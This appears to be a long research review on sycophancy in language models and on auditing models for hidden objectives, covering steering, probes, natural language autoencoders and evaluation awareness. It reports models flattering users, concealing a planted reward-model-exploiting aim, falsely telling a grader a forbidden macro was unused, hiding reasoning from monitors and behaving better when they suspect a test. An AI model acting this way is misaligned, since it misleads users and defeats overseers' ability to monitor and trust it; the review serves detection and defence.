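*THESIS-MoE* (2026) builds the comparison into its definition, under which sycophancy is a change of answer that the user's stated belief causes. One simple way to measure it is

effect of the opinion = P(user's answer | user states it) − P(user's answer | neutral question)

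If a model gives a particular wrong answer 10% of the time on its own and 60% of the time after the user proposes it, the effect of the user's proposal is 50 percentage points. If the model already gives that answer 60% of the time on its own, the effect is zero.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested both sides of each topic because questions of taste have no correct answer to check against. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, told to act as a friend in a casual conversation, agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies. It disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies, so it seems to have had a stable preference for books rather than a tendency to agree with the user. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took, at an average rate of 93%.

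### What human raters reward

Developers often train assistants on human preferences. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a preference model (also called a reward model) to predict those choices, then train the assistant to write answers that this model scores highly. If people favour answers that agree with them, the assistant may learn to agree with its users.

Sharma and colleagues studied which answers people prefer, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and truthfulness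 also raised that chance.

The researchers also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake higher still, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Those sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive, since the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Other results suggest that human preferences are only part of the cause. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before training with the preference model began, and when the researchers used the preference model to choose among several answers from an earlier model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

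Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by considering whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the dataset Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in a second dataset and 1.5 in a third, and it was often largest where the user was right. Results for invalid claims on moral and personal matters differed between datasets. Agreeable answers had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment, which samples raters in five countries.

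Raters therefore don't always reward flattery, and better ratings may not be enough to remove it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that sycophancy can increase after training. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

### Penalising a direction, then supplying it

If raters don't reliably notice sycophancy, a probe might notice it for them. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on the activations of a reward model as it read sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. They then subtracted the probe's score S from the original reward R:

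new reward = R − λS

If λ is 0.5, a flattering answer with a reward of 5 and a sycophancy score of 3 gets an adjusted reward of 3.5. A balanced answer with a reward of 4.5 and a sycophancy score of −1 gets 5, so it now ranks above the flattering one, which the original reward model scored higher.

Papadatos and Freedman tested this on feedback about 300 poems. An open model, OpenChat-3.5, wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. They measured how much more often the feedback became more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. With more answers to choose from, this gap widened under the original reward and narrowed under the new one. They only selected among finished answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained against the probe would learn to evade it.

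Papadatos and Freedman describe earlier work that tried to reduce sycophancy through training data alone, by fine-tuning models on examples in which the correct answer did not depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by 20% on average on one benchmark, but not on two others.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activation space that correspond to traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can extract a persona vector from only a written description of the trait. A developer can then monitor the trait by measuring activations along the vector, or suppress it by subtracting the vector from the activations while the model writes.

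A third use is preventative steering, in which the developer adds the sycophancy vector while fine-tuning the model on data that might make it sycophantic, and removes the vector afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model toward the sycophantic answers in the data, training changes the weights less to produce them.

Preventative steering works only partly. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data chosen to instil a trait, which raised measured trait expression to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering they tried, sycophancy ended at 27.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4% in Qwen2.5-14B. MMLU scores hardly changed.

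### One feature in three Qwen models

A model that gives in to users too easily might also give in to harmful requests. If so, reducing sycophancy could strengthen refusal even for kinds of request that safety training never covered. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this idea on three Qwen3.5 base models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

They began by looking for a sycophancy feature. For each model they prepared 1,750 queries, split equally among seven situations in which agreeing with the user conflicts with good judgement:

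- bad plans
- requests for emotional validation
- false factual premises
- faulty reasoning
- questionable conduct
- biased judgements
- harmful requests

The model answered each query twice, once instructed to be sycophantic and once instructed to be independent. The researchers used 1,400 of the pairs of answers to find the feature and kept the other 350 queries for testing.

They passed the activations for both answers through an existing sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they averaged its five strongest activations among the first 128 tokens of an answer, then compared the two answers:

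contrast = average over all pairs of (strength in sycophantic answer − strength in independent answer)

If a feature has a strength of 6 in a sycophantic answer and 1 in its independent partner, that pair contributes a difference of 5 to the average. The researchers kept only the feature with the largest average difference, out of 32,768 features in the smallest and largest models and 65,536 in the 9B model. The chosen feature was among the 50 with the largest differences in 47.7% of individual pairs in the 2B model and 78.0% in the largest model.

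They then steered the models with the feature on the held-out queries to check that it influences behaviour. In the 2B model, adding the feature turned 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic (87.7%). Subtracting it at the same strength turned only 109 of 190 sycophantic answers independent (57.4%). Repetitive or unclear answers did not count as successes in either direction.

Wang and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry. The reason may be that a model can add praise and reassurance to almost any answer, but to reply independently to a bad plan it has to identify the plan's flaws, and subtracting a flattery feature wouldn't identify them.

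### Adding the feature during training

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. As the model learned to predict each token of an answer, they added the feature's direction, multiplied by a strength β, to the residual stream. They removed this addition before every test. They call the method compensatory feature injection, and it resembles preventative steering.

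They explain the effect with a simplified model of training. Let a be the amount of sycophancy that the weights produce by themselves along the chosen direction. Training pulls the total, a + β, toward the level in the examples with a force w, while the weights resist moving from their starting point with a force ρ. The two balance at

a = (w × (target − β) + ρ × start) / (w + ρ)

Suppose the weights start at 0, the target is 10, w is 4 and ρ is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning, with β at 0, leaves the weights at 8. If researchers inject 5 units during training, the weights end at 4, and only those 4 units remain once the injection stops. If they inject −5, the weights must also offset the injection, so they end at 12. Adding a direction during training can therefore make a model less sycophantic afterwards, even if adding it while the model writes makes it more sycophantic.

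The results mostly supported this explanation. The researchers tested every model without injection on 400 new prompts. The largest model gave sycophantic answers to 345 of them after ordinary fine-tuning and to 131 after training with β at +5, a reduction of 62.0%. In the 2B model, the same dose lowered the rate by 43 percentage points. Modest negative doses raised sycophancy in all three models, as expected.

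Random features from the autoencoder served as controls. At small doses, reversing the sign of the chosen feature changed the sycophancy rate by an average of 36.8 points in the 2B model, 6.5 in the 9B model and 41.0 in the largest. For the best random feature, the changes were 1.2, 0.8 and 15.0 points. But at stronger doses, random features reduced sycophancy in the largest model at least as much as the chosen one did. Apparently, a large enough disturbance during training can interfere with learning regardless of the disturbance's direction.

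The 62.0% reduction is relative to a model that Wang and colleagues had deliberately made sycophantic. It shows that injection can limit what a model learns from bad examples, which is different from correcting an assistant that already flatters its users. A developer who knew which examples were sycophantic could leave them out, so injection would be most useful for data worth keeping for other reasons. The experiment also doesn't show that injection needs a sparse autoencoder, because they did not compare their feature with a plain difference of means.

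### Little change in direct refusal

Wang and colleagues then gave the models 296 clearly harmful requests. In the largest model, the training that cut sycophancy by 62.0% raised refusals from 237 to 242. In the 2B model, the refusal rate fell by 7.1 percentage points, and the model gave harmful help more often. The 9B model, tested at a stronger dose, refused slightly less often than after ordinary fine-tuning.

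Negative injection made all three models much more sycophantic but did not consistently make them refuse less. The refusal rate stayed the same in the 9B model, rose slightly in the largest and fell modestly in the smallest. Some random directions improved refusal at least as much as the sycophancy feature did, so even the five extra refusals in the largest model can't be attributed to lower sycophancy.

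This is a fairly strong negative result because the test's design somewhat favored the hypothesis. One of the seven situations used to find the feature consisted of harmful requests, so the sycophantic answers in those pairs complied with them. But Arditi and colleagues found that refusal has its own direction, and a model can presumably become less flattering without any change in that direction.

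Tang and colleagues got similarly mixed results with persona vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, preventative steering against sycophancy raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 8.2% to 11.9%, but lowered compliance with unsafe requests on another from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on the first benchmark didn't change, while compliance on the second rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run. Steering with the hallucination vector had a much larger effect, lowering attack success on the first benchmark by 39 to 85 percentage points across the three models. Much of that drop may have come from repairing refusal behavior that fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have damaged.

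### Refusal under pressure

A plain request for harmful help contains little to suggest that a refusal would disappoint anyone. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the 296 requests with one of four endings added to each. The endings urged the model to answer and appealed to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. In one, the user said that being turned away "would feel like a betrayal".

The table shows the percentage of requests that each version refused. The injections in this test were stronger, with β at +10, +80 and +30 in order of model size.

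| Version of the model | Refused when asked directly | Refused under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, original | 41.9 | 65.2 |
| 2B, sycophantic fine-tuning | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| 2B, the same with injection | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| 9B, original | 87.2 | 90.9 |
| 9B, sycophantic fine-tuning | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| 9B, the same with injection | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| 35B, original | 88.9 | 91.9 |
| 35B, sycophantic fine-tuning | 80.4 | 64.2 |
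| 35B, the same with injection | 85.8 | 90.5 |

Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers made all three models worse at refusing under pressure, and injection recovered much of the loss. The largest model regained 78 of its 82 lost refusals (95%), and the 9B model regained 43 of 75. A stricter comparison, limited to the 235 requests that both fine-tuned versions of the largest model refused when asked directly, also favored injection. Under pressure, the ordinary version alone gave harmful help on 54 of these requests, and the injected version alone on none.

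These versions of the models do benefit, but it is less clear that lower sycophancy is the cause. In the 2B model, injection raised direct refusal by 33.8 points and refusal under pressure by only 17.6, so the improvement was not specific to pressure. Half that dose had lowered direct refusal in the same model, so a steady link between sycophancy and refusal seems unlikely. Wang and colleagues did not test random directions under pressure, although strong random injections had also reduced sycophancy in the largest model. They describe the training settings behind the recovery as exploratory.

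The original models' results are also puzzling, because all three refused more often under pressure than without it. Telling a model not to refuse may make it more obvious that other assistants turn down such requests. If so, the endings measure more than how well a model resists a user's disappointment.

### Several behaviours under one name

The search for a single sycophancy feature assumes that sycophancy is a single thing inside the model. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* by separating sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. For example, agreeing with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic, while agreeing with one who believes that it is 6 is genuine. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody offered an opinion, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

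Each behaviour had its own difference-of-means direction at every layer of Qwen3-30B. In early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

Steering could also change one behaviour without much effect on the others. Across the layers of Qwen3-30B, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 points, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0. The separation was less clear but still present on a harder set of questions about popular misconceptions. In a follow-up by the same group, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most of the excessive praise exaggerated the quality of users' work. A model could therefore stop endorsing false claims and still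 praise users' work too highly.

Sycophantic agreement may divide further, into giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the two. In Gemma-3-12B, probes trained on one kind detected the other well, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91, and the steering directions were similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROCs were only 0.70 and 0.61, and the steering directions were nearly perpendicular. A developer therefore can't assume that a division found in one model exists in another. In Llama, steering with two separate directions lowered opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction.

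Different kinds of pressure from the user can also involve different components. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used activation patching to find attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion. Mostly the same heads did this in multiple-choice and open questions. But when the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer.

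Steering a model away from sycophancy may reduce all agreement, including agreement with facts. Buchan computed a direction from answers that agreed with the user and answers that disagreed, then steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward disagreement. Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell by 89%. Agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14% from a similar starting level. A test using only false claims would have missed this second drop, because the model already rejected those claims. Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different regions of the activation space, but the steering direction overlapped with both about equally. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided most of this problem by computing separate directions for agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones.

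In Buchan's experiment, removing the prompt's instruction to act as a friend worked better than steering. The model then agreed with users on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time, and still agreed with every correct fact. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that instruction had caused the sycophancy, and a developer can't stop users from writing such prompts.

### A flattering style or a withheld belief

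Sycophancy worries safety researchers most when a model has computed the right answer but outputs what the user would prefer instead. A detector for this behavior would be much more valuable than one for overly enthusiastic prose, and Wang and colleagues' feature could be either kind of detector.

The way they found it makes style a likely explanation. The researchers told the models to write the sycophantic answers, and warmth may well be what most consistently distinguishes these from independent answers. Scoring each feature by its five strongest tokens could favour one that responds to a few effusive phrases. The judge model that measured the results also looked for excessive flattery, approval-seeking and validation. All of this could occur without the model holding a different view from the one it expresses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the models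 recognised a request as harmful, so the idea that a model recognises the harm but complies to please the user remains a hypothesis. One way to test it would be to use the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues separated from refusal.

Vennemeyer and colleagues come closer, since their models could demonstrably give the right answers. They found that a model's activations differ between repeating a user's false claim and repeating a true one. However, a direction that only tracked whether the claim was true could produce much of this difference. They leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

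Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that a user's opinion may influence a model before it has a finished answer to withhold. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the final token position around layer 12, while an answer became readable there only from layer 17. Certain later heads retrieved the correct answer when the user gave no opinion, but retrieved the user's answer when the user proposed a wrong one. The opinion therefore seems to change what the model retrieves, although the correct answer could still be present at other positions. Switching off a small set of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

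A black-box experiment on much stronger models gives similar evidence. People who flatter to win approval tend to stop when their target can't hear them. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim swayed the models about equally in both cases. Claims from apparently reliable sources, such as a reference work, swayed them more than the user's belief did. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy comes largely from giving unsupported claims too much weight as evidence. The experiment can't rule out that training for approval instilled a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user won't see the answer. It also covered only factual multiple-choice questions, so it provides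 little evidence about praise.

If they are right, reducing sycophancy also makes models less likely to accept valid corrections, an effect that most of the experiments here did not measure. In a test where half of the user's suggestions corrected the model's own mistakes, Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% of the suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. Opus 5 therefore looks far less sycophantic, but it also rejected many valid corrections. When a reliable source made the suggestions, Opus 5 adopted 27% of them and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable sources. In open models, Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, and this also weakened the models' ability to accept well-founded corrections. The heads that Chen and colleagues switched off might also help models accept corrections,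 since a user's stated opinion is sometimes correct.

Suppressing a feature for flattering style avoids some of this difficulty, because a model can become less effusive and still accept a correction. The feature could also help a developer find fawning reviews of bad poems, but it would probably miss cases where a model agrees with a user, in a neutral tone, that 18 − 12 is 5.

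## Auditing models for concealed aims and unspoken reasoning

A flattering answer serves an aim that is fairly easy to guess, and a tester can check the guess by changing what the user claims to like. An answer is subversive if it serves an aim that the model doesn't disclose, even if nothing in the answer is false. For example, if someone asks for an omelette recipe and the model adds chocolate, the recipe is odd but not a lie, and it doesn't reveal why the chocolate is there. A tester who doesn't know the aim doesn't know which part of the prompt to change.

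### A planted aim and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden aim so that others could practise finding it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. A feature for flattering users might not reveal this aim, because it was directed at the reward models rather than at users.

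*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses the model and describes how it got its aim. Its training data included invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. Marks and colleagues found that it also acted on preferences left out of this training, so it seemed to have learned the general aim rather than 47 separate habits.

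Four teams who knew nothing of this then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden aim, using SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed to find the aim. The exercise can't show how much reading the activations helped, because every team that could read them could also read the documents about the Oxford study.

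A later experiment by Bricken and colleagues, with AI agents as auditors, comes closer to separating the two. The agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that an SAE may work mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating data. A developer who has the data can search it directly, and there might be no incriminating document to find if the aim emerged from many unrelated examples.

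### Written reasoning as evidence

The easiest place to look for an undisclosed aim is the model's written reasoning, which a second model can read without access to activations. But written reasoning may be becoming less useful as evidence. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, so it can also take more into account without leaving text for a monitor to read.

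OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Forkast, a measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability across most output lengths. Forkast links the decline to recurrent depth, a design in which a model can pass its activations through the same layers several times before writing a token. OpenAI says this design explains little or none of the decline.

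Written reasoning still has value. Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often. But Astra is also harder to monitor, so some of the drop could come from missed cases.

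The same gap affects measurements of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its measure counts only metagaming that appears in the written reasoning. A developer has to look at activations to find metagaming that the model doesn't write down.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in a few short paragraphs of English. They are not limited to a property chosen in advance or to the features in a dictionary.

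An NLA has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a token's vector would normally go, and it writes an explanation. The activation reconstructor reads only that explanation and produces a vector. It has just the early part of the original model, up to the layer from which the activation came. Training tries to minimise the difference between the two vectors:

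loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the explanation, and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error. The researchers express the result as the share of variation that the reconstruction explains:

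share explained = 1 − (loss / loss from always guessing the average activation)

Suppose an activation is (2, 1, 3), the average activation is (1, 1, 1), and the reconstruction is (2, 1, 2). The squared error is 1 for the reconstruction and 5 for the average, so the share explained is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8 over many activations.

The objective doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable. Two copies of a model could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs did produce garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this with a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stopped, then trained both modules of the NLA on these descriptions before reinforcement learning. The descriptions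 were guesses, since Opus 4.5 saw none of the Claude activations that the NLA was being trained to describe, and the researchers concede that using them introduces unknown biases.

The researchers looked for a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the explanations seem to carry most of their information in their ordinary meaning. On tests with known answers, the explanations also became more informative over the course of training, although some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

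### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five examples, each involving a different language, the NLAs' explanations mentioned that language long before the model wrote anything in it. One prompt's mention of vodka did not seem to explain why the model answered in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian before the model reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne".

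The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they looked. This is unusually good confirmation, because the explanations led to a prediction about something outside the model that anyone with the data could check. The behaviour was a training fault and involved no concealed aim.

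A case from the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, is closer to subversion. In a training task, the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a variable to its script stating that it hadn't. NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead the grader. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning. Anyone reading the script could have noticed that the variable was false, but the NLA explanations also gave its purpose, which is much harder to verify.

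To test whether explanations like this describe something a model uses, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a line in its instructions offered a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited explanations that described even numbers as rewarded to describe them as penalised. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the resulting activations, at a single token of the prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often with this steering than with steering in a random direction.

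Since the edit contained no instruction to prefer odd numbers, it probably changed how the model represented the reward. But the demonstration is fragile, because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not recur in the public version of the model.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic also used NLAs to study whether Opus 4.6 could tell that it was being tested. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test, but an NLA explanation contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model treats the scenario as a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in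 a real situation.

To measure this across many tests, the researchers took explanations for 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a response as showing awareness if an AI grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations. Two of the researchers labelled 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found signs of test awareness in the explanations for 16% of responses to a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in writing. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. It exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

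The comparison with ordinary conversations matters because the measure is sensitive to rare mistakes. If one explanation in a thousand mentioned a test for no good reason, sampling 50 per response would flag about 5% of responses. The low rate in real conversations suggests that stray mentions are rarer than that, at least on ordinary subjects. In a second set of controls, from Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant, two of 50 conversations were flagged. Both were about designing evaluations, so the measure can flag conversations that discuss tests but aren't tests themselves.

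Nobody can observe what a model believes about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether measured awareness fell when prompts became more realistic. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical into a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the changes were within the margin of error.

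They also steered the model along a direction computed by comparing a prompt that described a test with a matched prompt that did not. On six evaluations, steering toward awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. This is weaker evidence than the realism edits, because an NLA that only picked up the topic of testing would also respond to that direction. The realism edits instead change the situation the model has to judge.

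The measure can also miss awareness that the model puts in writing. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it might be in a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. The measure samples only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, but even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion omitted it. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare evaluations, and do not treat a figure of 20% as a 20% chance that the model believes it is being tested. They also note that a linear probe or a follow-up question to the model might detect the same awareness.

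Later models show more awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes how Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge score each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The direction matters because a model that behaves better during tests is much more worrying than one that puts less effort into scenarios it finds contrived.

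### Finding the planted aim without its training data

Anthropic used the model from the blind audit to compare NLAs with other auditing tools. This time the researchers trained their NLA and SAE on generic text that did not include the Oxford documents. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original study. It could question the target model and use whichever tools the researchers gave it. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the target model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, not just list the habits.

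Without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time. Anthropic reports that agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found explanations that referred to known biases of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that connected the chocolate to reward models. It did not reliably help in any version of the test.

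With a success rate of 12–15%, an audit of this kind usually fails. Plain text search worked well when the agent had the right data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than agents that could also search the data from later training, because those agents spent most of their effort on the later data. NLAs did not help agents that had only the pretraining data, and they did not help agents find significantly more of the model's odd habits. They mainly helped an agent connect a habit it had already seen to the aim behind it.

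Some of the advantage came from knowledge that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Text from NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but did not refer to reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued. They finalized the new rules before grading the full set of runs.

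It is also unclear where the information in the explanations came from. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the Oxford documents. When it received an activation from a chocolate omelette recipe, it may have decoded the hidden aim from that activation, or it may have decoded only the chocolate and filled in the aim from its training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the model's latent knowledge, which is compatible with both possibilities. The information is useful to an auditor either way, but its source matters if someone wants to use an explanation as evidence of what the model was processing when it wrote a particular answer.

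### Invented details

The verbalizer's explanations also contain invented details. One explanation of an activation from a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that was not in the text. Another, for a passage on Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention.

The researchers had a smaller Claude model check such claims against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually still related to the subject. Claims repeated in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

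All of these checks concern the input, which a researcher can read, but no such text exists for checking a claim that the model wants to mislead its grader. The rate of false claims about the input stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of the same kind probably won't eliminate them. Anthropic looks for recurring themes and confirms them by other means.

A model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. An NLA built from that model might then miss the trigger too.

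The method also requires a lot of computation. A verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, which rules out monitoring a model continuously during training.

An NLA's verbalizer is a large language model that describes activations in text, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence. The text can suggest what an activation contains, but not how the audited model computed it.

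### Reading one word at a time

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, a simpler tool from Anthropic that also puts activations into words, but with much less room for fabrication. It estimates how strongly an activation pushes a model toward outputting each token in its vocabulary, either immediately or later.

The lens relies on derivatives, which measure how much a small change in one quantity alters another. Suppose that moving an activation by 0.1 along one direction raises the model's later score for the word "trick" by 0.3 on one prompt and has no effect on two others. The rates of change are 3, 0 and 0, for an average of 1. Moving it by 0.1 along a second direction raises the score by 0.2 on all three prompts, for an average of 2. The lens links "trick" more strongly to the second direction, because it favours a general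 tendency to say the word over an effect confined to one context. In practice, the researchers average over many token positions in 1,000 prompts. This produces one matrix J for each layer, and the scores for an activation h are

scores = W × J × h

where W is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This leaves out a rescaling step. The highest-scoring words serve as a description of the activation.

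In safety tests, the lens found words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that were not explicit in the model's output. It also produced "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit errors in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one trained to write malicious code.

The lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests. When the researchers ablated the corresponding representations, the model in some cases showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. This is directly relevant to the missing information about Mythos 5.2, because it suggests that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is. This interpretation assumes that the ablation removed only the model's recognition of the test. A representation of "fictional" could also help a model judge what is at stake, and removing it might impair that judgement.

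The lens applies fixed matrices to an activation, so it can't make up a story about a white jacket. But its output is limited to concepts that fit into a single token, and is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A list such as "reward, bias" is also ambiguous, because the model could be exploiting its reward model or just thinking about the subject. The researchers describe the lens as an approximate and incomplete view of the structure they want to measure.

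### Probes for deception and cheating

If developers know what they are looking for, they can train a probe for it. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One of their training sets contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

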